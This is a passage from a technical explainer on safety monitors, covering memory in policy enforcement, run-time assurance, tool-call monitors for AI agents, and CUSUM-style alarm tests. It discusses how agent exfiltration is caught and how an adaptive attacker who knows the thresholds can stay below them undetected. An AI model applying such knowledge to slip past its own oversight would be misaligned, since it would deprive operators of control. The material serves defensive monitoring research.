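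The SEC also criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. The comparison would have shown millions of orders going out for 212 coming in. Before the accident, the market access rule required brokers to block erroneous orders that exceeded price or size limits "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time", as well as orders that looked like duplicates. Regulators had therefore recognised that checking each order separately might not be enough.

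The Knight case shows that many small trades can add up to enormous damage, and that a limit on the total doesn't help if it can't stop the next order. It isn't a clean test of a per-step monitor, because the SEC doesn't show that each order passed a check as it left the router, and the price cap didn't apply to these orders.

Both accidents show that per-step limits are not always enough, even when nobody is trying to get around them, but they don't show how often this happens. Investigators studied these cases because one killed 265 people and the other cost a company $460 million. Estimating a rate would also require counting the sequences that passed every check and did no harm, and the smaller losses that nobody investigated.

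## How much memory does a monitor need?

A running total, checked before every order, could have stopped Knight's router within seconds and would have taken very little memory. How much memory a monitor needs depends on the rule it enforces, and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules a monitor can enforce with a given amount of memory.

Suppose a company lets a program place orders, read files and send messages, under three rules:

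- No order may exceed 100 units.
- The orders in one day may not add up to more than 1,000 units.
- After reading a confidential file, the program may not send any data.

The order limit needs no memory, because each order includes its size. The daily limit needs a counter. If orders come in whole units, the counter holds a number from 0 to 1,000, which fits in ten bits. For one file, the file rule needs a single bit to record whether the program has read it.

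The file rule therefore takes less storage than the daily limit, but it is harder to enforce. The monitor has to keep the record of the read for as long as the program runs, while the daily counter resets at midnight. The monitor also has to recognise every way the program could read the file or send data, whereas an order is easy to identify.

### Monitors as automata

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, models a monitor as an automaton, an abstract machine that is always in one of a set of states. Before the program takes a step a, the monitor looks up

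next state = δ(q, a)

where q is the monitor's current state and δ is a table of permitted moves. If the table has an entry for that state and step, the program goes ahead and the monitor moves to the next state. If there is no entry, the monitor stops the program.

| Rule | States the monitor needs | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| No order above 100 units | 1 | Any order above 100 |
| No more than 1,000 units a day | 1,001, one for each total from 0 to 1,000 | An order that would take the total above 1,000 |
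| No sending after reading the file | 2, "not read" and "read" | Any sending in the state "read" |

An output-range monitor with fixed limits is an automaton with one state. The file rule, with its two states, is Schneider's own example.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen. In any run that breaks such a rule, the violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can undo it. All three of the company's rules are safety properties. A rule that every paying customer must eventually receive the goods is not, because the goods could always still arrive later. More memory wouldn't help the monitor enforce that rule, because memory can only record what has already happened.

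A 60-second deadline would make the delivery rule a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because the deadline would pass even if the monitor stopped the program. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

Memory is also not enough to establish whether a secret has leaked. In the strict sense, a leak depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't contain this information. Schneider notes that monitors get around this by enforcing a stricter rule. The ban on all sending after a read is one such rule, but it also blocks harmless messages.

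### Keeping only part of the history

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, studied monitors that store the set of past actions but not their order. These monitors can enforce several rules that organisations use. One is the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one bank's files may not open those of a competing bank. To enforce it, the monitor only needs a list of the files each consultant has opened.

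Fong also proves that some rules can't be enforced with the set alone. The proof uses four actions, a, b, c and d, and a rule that allows only two complete sequences, a-b-c-d and b-a-d-c. After a-b the next action must be c, and after b-a it must be d. But both beginnings leave the monitor with the same set, {a, b}, so if it permits d after b-a, it also permits d after a-b, which breaks the rule.

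The monitor can't enforce the daily order limit for a similar reason. It stores the same set after ten orders of 100 units as after one, so it can't distinguish a total of 1,000 units from a total of 100. Time-stamping each order would solve this, but Fong points out that a monitor that stores a set of time-stamped actions can enforce everything that one with a full history can.

Fong ranks monitors by the information they keep, from no memory up to the full history, and proves that a monitor that can distinguish more histories can enforce more rules. Deleting the right records can also help a monitor enforce a rule. For example, an editor may be required to have a document checked again after every change. A monitor that keeps only the set of past actions can't enforce this, because once the set contains "edited" and "checked", a second edit doesn't change it, and the monitor can't detect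 that the check is out of date. A monitor that deletes "checked" after every edit can enforce the rule, and it stores less.

### Letting the limit depend on the state

Often the monitor doesn't have to store the past because the present state already reflects it, as with the water level in the tank or Knight's share positions.

The limit itself can then change with the state. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car driving towards a wall. If the brakes can slow the car by a metres per second every second, and the wall is d metres away, the highest safe speed is

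v = √(2ad)

With a = 8, this comes to 40 metres per second at a distance of 100 metres, 20 at 25 metres and 4 at 1 metre. The monitor needs only the current distance and speed, not a record of the journey. A fixed rule that the car must not touch the wall would allow a car to be two feet away at 100 miles an hour, when a crash is already inevitable. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that break no limit now from a smaller "safe set", in which the controller can keep the system within its limits from then on.

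A monitor can work without memory only if the state it measures includes everything about the past that still matters. The rudder limit on Flight 587 varied with airspeed but not with sideslip, and the danger came from the sideslip that had built up.

In software, the relevant past may leave no trace that a sensor could measure, so the monitor has to store the state itself. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this by labelling files. In the paper's example, an AI agent uploads a harmless report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory over the report and then issues the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory changed the report's label from "public" to "sensitive". A stateless check on the command would have to treat both uploads alike.

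The label carries over each time the inventory is copied, so the monitor doesn't need a list of the copies. It also restricts the agent less than the file rule does, because the agent can still upload an unrelated public file after copying the inventory.

Sistla and colleagues tested one set of rules on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. The first had 199 attacks and 218 harmless runs, and the second had 145 attacks and 1,372 harmless runs. The monitor blocked every attack they counted as in scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3 percent on the first benchmark and 5.0 percent on the second. They excluded runs involving things the monitor can't trace in detail, such as databases and background programs, and attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, so the result doesn't measure recall for all the attacks in the benchmarks.

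*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that a monitor should judge each proposed action based on everything the agent has done so far. In one example, an agent reads a database and then sends an email outside the company. This may leak data, though neither step alone reveals it. A label on the data could be enough to enforce a rule against this, without the full history. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

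### Handing control to a simpler controller

A monitor can also use the present state to predict unsafe states. In run-time assurance, an untrusted controller operates the system for as long as a trusted mechanism could still keep it safe. One common form, the Simplex architecture, has two controllers. The primary controller performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. The backup controller is simpler and only has to keep the system out of danger. When the monitor predicts an unsafe state, a switch transfers control to the backup.

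The backup controller has to take over while it can still recover. Suppose the tank, whose rim is at 1.1 metres, is filling at 2 millimetres a second, and the backup can close the inlet valve in 20 seconds. If the flow falls steadily as the valve closes, the level rises by another 20 millimetres, so the backup must take over by 1.08 metres. At half the filling speed, it could wait until the level reached 1.09 metres.

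Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance or have the monitor simulate the backup's recovery while the system runs. Hobbs and colleagues explain that calculating them in advance becomes very hard for complex systems. Simulation is usually manageable, but it becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs.

Some F-16 fighters have a system of the second kind, with the pilot as the primary controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

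The designers worked hard to avoid needless recoveries. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The engineers concluded from this that pilots wouldn't find an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot warned that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

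The safety guarantee depends on a correct model. If the tank's valve sticks and takes two minutes to close, the water rises by 120 millimetres instead of 20 and overflows, even though the monitor switched at the right time. Hobbs and colleagues write that when the real system differs significantly from the model, guarantees based on it are invalid. Engineers can allow for uncertainty, but this usually means switching earlier, which reduces the usable envelope.

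The monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. If the level sensor reads 30 millimetres low, the water is already over the rim when the reading reaches 1.08 metres. On the F-16, a faulty navigation sensor could make the rescue system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added hardware and software tests, and prevented the system from starting a recovery when a part it relies on has failed. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking that incoming data lie within a reasonable range, so simple range checks are still useful in a much more sophisticated monitor.

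Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), at NASA's Langley Research Center, describe Simplex as an emerging way to bring AI and other unverified software into safety-critical systems. Luo and colleagues' cooling controller is similar in that it has a conventional controller to fall back on.

### Predicting the effects of a tool call

An AI agent that handles files or email rarely has a backup controller that could finish its task safely. The monitor usually blocks the action instead. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, describe a cycle of three steps:

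1. The monitor intercepts a tool call t before it runs.
2. It predicts the state that would follow, s′ = Δ(s, t), where s is the current state and Δ is a description of what each tool does.
3. It checks s′ against the policy. If s′ is allowed, the tool runs and s′ becomes the current state. Otherwise the monitor blocks the call, keeps s and sends the agent feedback so that it can try something else.

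One monitor is designed for cases in which the state is uncertain. For example, an employee asks an agent to remove sensitive data from file A, combine the result with file B, and send the combined file to an outside company. A classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, estimates a 90 percent chance that A is sensitive and a 20 percent chance that B is. The tool that removes sensitive data fails 10 percent of the time.

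If these events are independent, the chance that sensitive data remains from A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of a leak from either file is

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the events may be linked, for instance if the tool always fails on the kind of data that A contains. In the worst case, the 10 percent of failures all occur when A is sensitive and B is not, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks transfers with a risk of 30 percent or more would allow this one under the first calculation and block it under the second.

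A monitor can also miss a risk if it turns each probability into a yes or no before combining them. In another of the paper's examples, a classifier rates two messages as 45 and 25 percent likely to contain confidential information. Both pass a limit of 50 percent per message, but the chance that at least one contains confidential information could be as high as 70 percent. A per-step range check on water levels has the same weakness.

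Computing the exact worst case takes too long for large problems, because each additional fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that the approximation never underestimates the worst case, although it may overestimate the worst case and block something harmless.

The researchers tested the method on 197 sequences of computer commands from one benchmark, Intercode, and 377 agent runs from another, ATBench. Intercode contains no data transfers, so they added one to the end of each sequence. They generated the probabilities at random and left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because they couldn't calculate the exact answer for those. The table gives the results for a risk threshold of 20 percent. Precision is the share of blocked actions that the monitor was right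 to block.

| Method | Intercode recall | Intercode precision | ATBench recall | ATBench precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New approximation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case method | 100% | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Simulation that assumes independence | 60.0% | 100% | 88.4% | 100% |
| Yes-or-no facts | 71.6% | 98.6% | 83.5% | 100% |

At thresholds of 50 and 80 percent, the new method's recall stayed at 100 percent, and its precision fell only once, to 98.3 percent on ATBench. It took an average of 221 milliseconds per task on Intercode and 303 on ATBench, compared with 1,015 and 7,227 for Praline. On six tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, it was slower than Praline, at 1,927 milliseconds compared with 330.

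The perfect recall is unsurprising, because the team counted an action as unsafe if its exact worst-case risk was above the threshold, and a method that never underestimates this risk can't miss such an action. The precision and speed are the more important findings. The test doesn't measure how many actual leaks the monitor would prevent. It also doesn't measure how much the monitor's memory contributes, because all four methods used the same history.

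### The costs of more memory

Fong's result might suggest that a monitor should store as much as possible, since it can ignore what it doesn't need, and storage is seldom the obstacle. Schneider describes rules that need an ever-growing memory but expects real security rules to need only a modest amount. Improving the daily order limit, for example, increases the memory it needs. A counter that resets at midnight allows 1,000 units just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period closes this gap, but the monitor then has to store the time and size of every order from the past day, which is still a small amount of data for a modern computer.

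Privacy is a stronger reason to store less. The file rule needs only one bit, whereas a full record of the program's activity would include the contents of the confidential file, giving the company a second copy to protect. Monitors that judge an agent by reading its transcript can't avoid this problem entirely, but for many other rules a counter or a label is enough.

The delay a monitor adds depends on how often it has to act and how much it calculates each time. Updating a counter takes almost no time. A worst-case calculation that takes a few hundred milliseconds is probably acceptable before an agent sends a file, but not before each command from a controller that issues a hundred a second.

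A long history can also make a cautious monitor useless. Suppose an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2 percent chance of being sensitive. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one file is sensitive is about 64 percent. If the monitor can't assume independence, the worst case is 50 × 2 = 100 percent, so it blocks the transfer at any threshold. Solko-Breslin and colleagues call this rise towards 100 percent the main limitation of their approach. Asking a person to approve the difficult cases would help at first, but they warn that people tire of such requests.

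Writing the rule may be the hardest part. Schneider points out that a program might have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the file rule works only if its author has identified them all. Solko-Breslin and colleagues had to describe the effect of each command by hand, and they doubt that this is practical for agents that write their own programs. Sistla and colleagues avoid some of this work by running each command in an isolated copy of the file system and observing what it does. Their monitor doesn't track how data moves inside a command, so if a program reads one file and later writes another, it treats data as having passed between them. This causes some of its false alarms.

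Rules about an agent's past actions are also hard to reuse. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers can check these actions with custom code, but they have to rewrite it for each application, and it is hard to audit. Special rule languages, such as the one in *VIGIL* (2026), let developers state conditions on the order of actions directly, but the monitor still needs a reliable record of what the agent did and where its data came from.

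A monitor that tracks earlier steps can still miss an error that a much simpler check would catch. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a test of two monitors for an agent that sends incident reports. The test did not use a language model. The stateful monitor tracked earlier steps, while the stateless one checked only the report's destination and whether its text contained a secret key. The stateless monitor couldn't enforce the rule about earlier steps because it received no history. The stateful monitor didn't observe whether the text contained a key, so it missed a leak that the stateless one detected. An operator who adds a stateful monitor therefore has good reason to keep the simple checks too.

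## How do stateless and stateful alarm tests work?

A model predicts each reading of a numerical signal, such as a water level. A stateless or stateful test of the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted readings, then determines whether to raise an alarm. A stateful monitor for such a signal often needs to store only one number between readings.

Urbina and colleagues surveyed research on detecting attacks this way and found that the vast majority of it used stateless tests. Researchers had not compared them with stateful tests, so their popularity is weak evidence that they work better.

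### Predicting the next reading

Some models predict from past readings alone. An autoregressive model multiplies each of the last few readings by a fixed weight and adds the results:

ŷₖ₊₁ = α₀ + α₁yₖ + α₂yₖ₋₁ + …

Here yₖ is the reading at step k, ŷₖ₊₁ is the prediction for the next step, and the α's are the weights. Engineers choose the weights that give the smallest errors on recorded data. With weights of 2 and −1, for instance, the model continues the latest trend, so after readings of 799 and 800 millimetres it predicts 801.

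Other models also use the controller's commands. For a water tank, the model follows from the fact that water doesn't appear or vanish:

ŷₖ₊₁ = yₖ + (inflow − outflow) / area

Suppose the tank has a base of 1.5 square metres, the open valve lets in 3 litres a second, and the pump removes 1.5 litres a second. The level then rises by 1 millimetre a second with the valve open and falls at the same rate with it closed. When the reading reaches 800 millimetres, the controller orders the valve to close. The table shows what happens one second later, in millimetres.

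| What the valve does | Reading | Prediction from past readings | Residual | Prediction using the command | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes as ordered | 799 | 801 | −2 | 799 | 0 |
| Sticks open | 801 | 801 | 0 | 799 | +2 |

The autoregressive model produces a residual when the valve works and none when it fails. The model that uses the command produces a residual only when the valve fails, as it should.

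For more complicated equipment, engineers write the second kind of model as a pair of equations:

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ

The commands are uₖ, and the state xₖ can include quantities that no sensor measures directly. A, B and C are tables of numbers that describe how the plant behaves. For the tank, the state is just the level, and A and C are both 1.

Because sensor noise makes it risky to trust each reading fully, Murguia and Ruths (2017) use a Kalman filter in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*. The filter keeps a running estimate of the state and corrects it by part of the residual at every step. The correction is smaller when the sensor is noisier.

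The model also has to include delays. In one stage of the SWaT treatment plant, a pump adds acid to the water to lower its pH. Urbina and colleagues found that the pH began to respond 35 time steps after the pump started and 20 steps after it stopped. A model without these delays would produce large residuals every time the pump switched on or off.

### The stateless test

The stateless test raises an alarm at step k if

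|rₖ| > τ

where rₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ is the residual, the vertical bars mean that its sign doesn't matter, and τ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.02 metres, a residual of 0.021 raises an alarm and one of 0.019 doesn't, even if it is the thousandth in a row.

A test is stateless if it compares only the current residual with the threshold, even if the model behind it has a memory. An autoregressive model, for example, uses several past readings, and a Kalman filter carries its estimate forward.

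### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up residuals over time. It starts with S₀ = 0 and updates the sum at every step:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ)

Sₖ is the sum so far, and δ is an allowance that the test subtracts at each step. The max(0, …) keeps the sum from going below zero. If the sum exceeds the threshold τ, the monitor raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero.

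Suppose the residual stays at 0.005 metres, the stateless threshold is 0.02, and the CUSUM has δ = 0.002 and τ = 0.03. The stateless test never fires, because 0.005 is below its threshold. The CUSUM grows by 0.005 − 0.002 = 0.003 at each step. After ten steps it is 0.030, which equals τ but doesn't exceed it, so the alarm goes off on the eleventh step, when the sum reaches 0.033.

The same arithmetic gives the response to other constant residuals:

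| Residual (metres) | Stateless test fires on step | CUSUM fires on step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | Never | Never |
| 0.003 | Never | 31 |
| 0.005 | Never | 11 |
| 0.010 | Never | 4 |
| 0.025 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.040 | 1 | 1 |

A residual of 0.002 never triggers the CUSUM because the allowance cancels it exactly. The allowance can therefore hide a serious fault. The valve that stuck open in the earlier example produced a residual of 2 millimetres, or 0.002 metres, every second. Neither test would detect it, and a tank with its rim at 1.1 metres would overflow five minutes after the valve should have closed. A plain range check with a limit of 1.0 metre on the level would catch this fault 100 seconds before the overflow.

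Urbina and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the acid stage at SWaT, with thresholds that gave each a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. When they faked a high pH reading to keep the acid pump running, both tests raised an alarm. They then made the pump stay on after commands to switch off, while it reported that it was off. Only the stateful test detected this, presumably because the individual residuals were small but persistent. These demonstrations used a few chosen attacks, and Urbina and colleagues point out that it is very easy to create attacks that a monitor can detect.

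### What the allowance and the threshold do

Sensors are noisy and models are imperfect, so residuals are rarely zero even when nothing is wrong. The allowance therefore has to be larger than the average absolute residual in normal operation. If that average is 0.001 metres and the allowance is 0.002 metres, the sum tends to fall by 0.001 metres per step and stays near zero.

With an allowance of only 0.0005, the sum would instead rise by about 0.0005 a step and cross the threshold of 0.03 after about 60 steps, even though the plant was working normally. Raising the threshold tenfold would only delay the false alarm to about the 600th step. Murguia and Ruths make the same point about their version of the test and add that an allowance that is too large may hide a fault or an attack.

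The allowance also determines how quickly the sum falls after a spike. One residual of 0.025 raises the sum to 0.023, which takes another twelve steps to return to zero if all later residuals are zero. A single spike therefore doesn't cause an alarm, but several in quick succession do.

Because the sum can't go below zero, a long quiet period can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. Without this rule, an hour of perfect predictions at one reading a second would bring the sum down to −7.2. A constant residual of 0.005 would then take about 40 minutes to trigger the alarm instead of 11 seconds.

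The threshold controls how much evidence triggers the alarm. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.06 delays the alarm for a constant residual of 0.005 from the eleventh step to the twenty-first, and makes noise less likely to cause a false alarm. The allowance alone determines which constant residuals the test eventually detects.

### Average run length

Engineers usually choose the allowance first and then set the threshold according to how many false alarms they can tolerate. The run length is the number of steps until an alarm. Its average should be long when the plant is working normally and short after something goes wrong. In normal operation,

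false-alarm rate = 1 / average run length

so a monitor that raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of readings has an average run length of 1,000. At one reading a second, this means a false alarm roughly every 17 minutes. At one reading an hour, it means one every six weeks. Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the time between false alarms for this reason, as an operator can tell at once whether it is acceptable.

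They measure this time by running the test on a recording of normal operation and dividing the recording's length by the number of alarms. For a CUSUM, they have to repeat the calculation for every threshold they consider, because each alarm resets the sum and changes its later values.

Murguia and Ruths calculate the false-alarm rate instead. The CUSUM has no simple exact formula for this rate, so they divide the range between zero and the threshold into narrow bands. They use the distribution of the noise to work out the chance that the sum will move from any band to any other, or past the threshold, in one step. These chances give the average number of steps to a false alarm, and narrower bands make the answer more accurate. An engineer can then adjust the threshold until the calculated rate matches the desired one.

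### Other tests

The chi-squared test compares the residual with the normal amount of noise. For one sensor, it calculates

z = r² / σ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the residual, a measure of its usual spread. The monitor raises an alarm if z exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 9 gives exactly the same alarms as a stateless test with a limit of three standard deviations. With several sensors, the test combines all their residuals into one value of z. It keeps no history in either case.

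A moving window adds up the values from the last few steps. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) applies one to z. A window of length one is the ordinary chi-squared test, and longer windows increasingly resemble a CUSUM that never resets. The threshold has to rise with the length of the window because z averages 1 for a single sensor even when nothing is wrong. A large residual counts in full until it drops out of the window.

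The exponentially weighted moving average forgets gradually:

Eₖ = λ|rₖ| + (1 − λ)Eₖ₋₁

With λ = 0.3, the latest residual has a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21 and the one before that 0.147. Setting λ to 1 removes the memory, which makes the test stateless. If the residual stays at 0.005, the average approaches 0.005 but never exceeds it, whereas a CUSUM keeps growing. The average can still detect the problem because averaging reduces noise, which allows a lower threshold.

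| Test | What it compares with the threshold | What it keeps from earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | Latest residual | Nothing |
| Chi-squared | Latest squared residual, relative to the noise | Nothing |
| Moving window | Sum over the last few steps | Each value in the window |
| Weighted average | Average that favours recent steps | One number |
| CUSUM | Sum of residuals minus allowances | One number |

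### A century of quality control

These tests come from manufacturing. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched a modern control chart in a memo on 16 May 1924, according to *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A factory using a Shewhart chart plots a measurement, such as the thickness of a part, and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from the average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about one point in 371 falls that far from the average by chance.

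A Shewhart chart is a stateless test whose limits depend on what the process usually does. NIST distinguishes these control limits from specification limits, which are used to judge whether the product will work. Wolsing and colleagues' range check learned control limits.

Engineers at Western Electric added rules that give the chart some memory. One raises an alarm after eight points in a row fall on the same side of the average, and another after two out of three points fall more than two standard deviations from the average on the same side. The rules make the chart more sensitive to slow drifts, but they increase false alarms from one in 371 points to about one in 92.

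The statistician E. S. Page published the CUSUM in 1954. It builds on a test by Abraham Wald, in which an inspector decides after each observation that all is well, that something has changed, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Murguia and Ruths explain that Page's method amounts to repeating Wald's test. Each time the sum falls to zero, the inspector in effect concludes that all is well and starts again.

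Factories usually keep two sums, one for readings above the target and one for readings below it, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out. If residuals alternate between +0.005 and −0.005, neither sum in the earlier example would pass 0.003, while the version that ignores signs would raise an alarm on the eleventh step. Keeping the signs therefore avoids a false alarm if the alternation is harmless noise, but misses the fault if the alternation is the fault.

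### Small shifts and large jumps

NIST's handbook gives average run lengths for both charts after the process has moved permanently away from its target. The CUSUM here has an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations and a threshold of 5.

| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM | Shewhart chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 140 | 281 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 44.0 |
| 1.5 | 5.75 | 14.97 |
| 2 | 4.01 | 6.30 |
| 2.5 | 3.11 | 3.24 |
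| 3 | 2.57 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.01 | 1.19 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart. With these settings it also raises fewer false alarms, averaging 465 points between them, according to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compared with 371 for the Shewhart chart.

As a rough check, after a shift of one standard deviation, the CUSUM gains about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per step, so it takes about ten steps to reach 5. On the Shewhart chart, the upper limit is two standard deviations above the new average, so each point has a 2.3 percent chance of crossing it, and the average wait is 44 points.

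For shifts of three standard deviations or more, the Shewhart chart is faster. At three, the new average lies exactly on the limit, so half of all points cross it and the average wait is two steps. The CUSUM's running sum grows by about 2.5 standard deviations a step and usually takes two or three steps to trigger an alarm. The Shewhart chart is less than one step faster on average, but one step can matter if steps are long or the damage happens quickly.

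One of NIST's worked examples shows the difference. A process has a target of 325, and the thirteenth measurement jumps to 328.3. A Shewhart chart, with an upper limit of 326.9, would raise an alarm immediately. The CUSUM in the example reaches only 3.0 on that measurement, below its threshold of 4.2, and raises an alarm on the fourteenth. But two of the next six measurements fall back inside the Shewhart limits, so an operator who looked only at those two would think the problem had gone away.

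Changing the allowance changes the shift size at which the Shewhart chart becomes faster than the CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends an allowance of half the shift that the engineer most wants to detect. For that shift, the CUSUM then has the shortest average delay of any chart with the same false-alarm rate. A small allowance makes the CUSUM slower on large shifts. An operator who worries about both small and large shifts can run the two tests side by side, but this causes some extra false alarms.

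All these run lengths assume that the noise is normally distributed and that the engineer knows its average and spread. NIST warns that the true run lengths may be quite different when the limits are based on little data. Lopsided noise can also make false alarms more likely. In one of the NIST handbook's examples, which counts rare defects, the chance of crossing the upper limit by accident is 0.9 percent instead of about 0.1 percent. Readings taken a second apart also tend to be similar, which can make the calculated run lengths wrong. A good model helps by removing the predictable part of the readings before the test.

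The table also assumes that the fault isn't designed to evade the monitor. An attacker who knows the allowance and the threshold can keep the residuals too small to trigger either test, which makes an average detection time meaningless.

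## How much deviation can stay undetected under each test?

For the same number of false alarms, a stateful test usually lets an undetected attacker cause less deviation than a stateless one does. Urbina and colleagues showed this by measuring how far an attacker could move a plant from its proper state without ever setting off an alarm. They used a water treatment testbed, records from a working utility and simulated power grids. The stateless test did better only at settings so sensitive that false alarms came less than 80 seconds apart.

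### Why recall doesn't help

Recall depends on which attacks the researchers try. Urbina and colleagues launched several random attacks on the acid stage of the SWaT plant, and the stateful test caught all of them, a recall of 100 percent. They then assumed an attacker who knows the plant model, the test and the threshold, and who always stays below that threshold. Recall against this attacker is zero by definition, so it can't distinguish a carefully tuned monitor from one that is switched off.

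Against the adaptive attacker assumed here, lowering the threshold reduces the damage but leaves recall at zero. The attacker responds by making smaller changes, which stay undetected but have to follow the plant's normal behaviour more closely. Researchers usually test a detector at several thresholds against one fixed set of attacks, and in that case a lower threshold catches more of them.

Few real attackers know this much about a plant, so the results that follow are worst cases. Cruder attacks, like the one in Florida, would probably set off an alarm.

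### Deviation against false alarms

Instead of recall, Urbina and colleagues report two measures for each threshold. The first is the largest undetected deviation per unit of time in a variable that matters for safety, such as the water level, and the second is the average time between false alarms in normal operation. Plotting the first against the second gives a curve for each test, and the test with the lower curve is safer at the same false alarm rate.

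Suppose two tests each raise one false alarm a day. If the first lets a tank's level drift by 5 centimetres an hour without an alarm and the second by 20, the first is better. Comparing tests requires both the false alarm rate and the size of the undetected drift. As Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, and one that raises an alarm at every step detects every attack.

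The deviation has to be measured per unit of time because even a slow drift can grow to any size if it lasts long enough. Engineers can also replace deviation with another measure of harm, such as the amount of spoiled product.

Researchers have a hard time measuring both false alarms and how far an undetected attack can move a plant in the same setting. Records from a working plant give realistic false alarms, but researchers can't attack the plant to see how far it moves. In a simulation they can attack anything, but the false alarms are less realistic. A testbed falls in between because it has real water and pumps, but an attack could break the pumps.

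### What each test permits

The earlier example had a stateless threshold of 0.02 metres, and a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.002 and a threshold of 0.03. If each prediction starts from the latest reading, as in the simple tank model, undetected errors can add up from one step to the next. Over n steps, the total error can't exceed

stateless test: n × threshold

CUSUM: threshold + n × allowance

without an alarm. The limits for the example, in metres, are:

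| Steps | Stateless test | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.23 |

The CUSUM allows a slightly larger error than the stateless test on the first step, but a much smaller one over a hundred steps. Neither test limits the total error, which in the long run can grow by 20 millimetres a step under the stateless test and by 2 millimetres a step under the CUSUM.

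Raising the threshold in either test reduces false alarms but allows more error to go undetected. Doubling the stateless threshold doubles the undetected error at every step, while doubling the CUSUM threshold adds 0.03 metres once, however long the attack lasts.

A stateless test could match the CUSUM's long-run limit if its threshold were as low as the allowance, 0.002 metres. But if the normal residuals follow a bell curve around zero and have an average size of 0.001 metres, about 11 percent of them would exceed that threshold. A monitor that takes one reading a second would then raise a false alarm about every nine seconds.

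### Overflowing a tank

In the first stage of the testbed, a controller opens the inlet when the water level reads 0.5 metres and closes it at 0.8. The tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so a false reading can cause a spill only if it is at least 0.3 metres too low when the inlet closes.

The companion report describes three single runs. In the first, the reported level dropped suddenly from 0.5 to 0.1 metres, and the stateless test raised an alarm because no tank can empty that fast. In the second, the false reading moved away from the true level gradually. The stateless test missed it and the tank overflowed, but the CUSUM raised an alarm. In the third, neither test raised an alarm, but the deviation was too small to cause an overflow.

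For the full comparison, Urbina and colleagues counted false alarms over eight hours of normal operation and used 20 undetected runs averaging 40 minutes. The stateless test prevented an overflow only with very low thresholds, which caused many false alarms. The stateful test prevented an overflow with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms.

The 170-minute average is a rough estimate because it corresponds to about three false alarms in eight hours. One more alarm would lower it to 120 minutes, and one fewer would raise it to 240.

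Urbina and colleagues give the CUSUM's allowance as 0.002, without a unit. If this means metres per one-second step, the test would permit an error of 0.3 metres within 150 seconds at any threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the reported result. The stateful test's advantage is consistent with the other experiments, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figures for this tank.

### Acidity and the quality of the model

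The testbed's acid stage has a backup controller in case the main one fails, but the backup did not prevent or detect the earlier attack on the pump. Only the stateful test detected it. Water with a pH below 5 can damage the plant's filter membranes, pipes and sensors.

Urbina and colleagues then kept the CUSUM and changed the model that predicts the pH. They compared a linear model with two nonlinear ones, which can represent effects that aren't proportional to their causes. The nonlinear models had orders of 50 and 100, where the order is roughly a measure of the model's size. The team ran ten undetected attacks that lasted four minutes on average.

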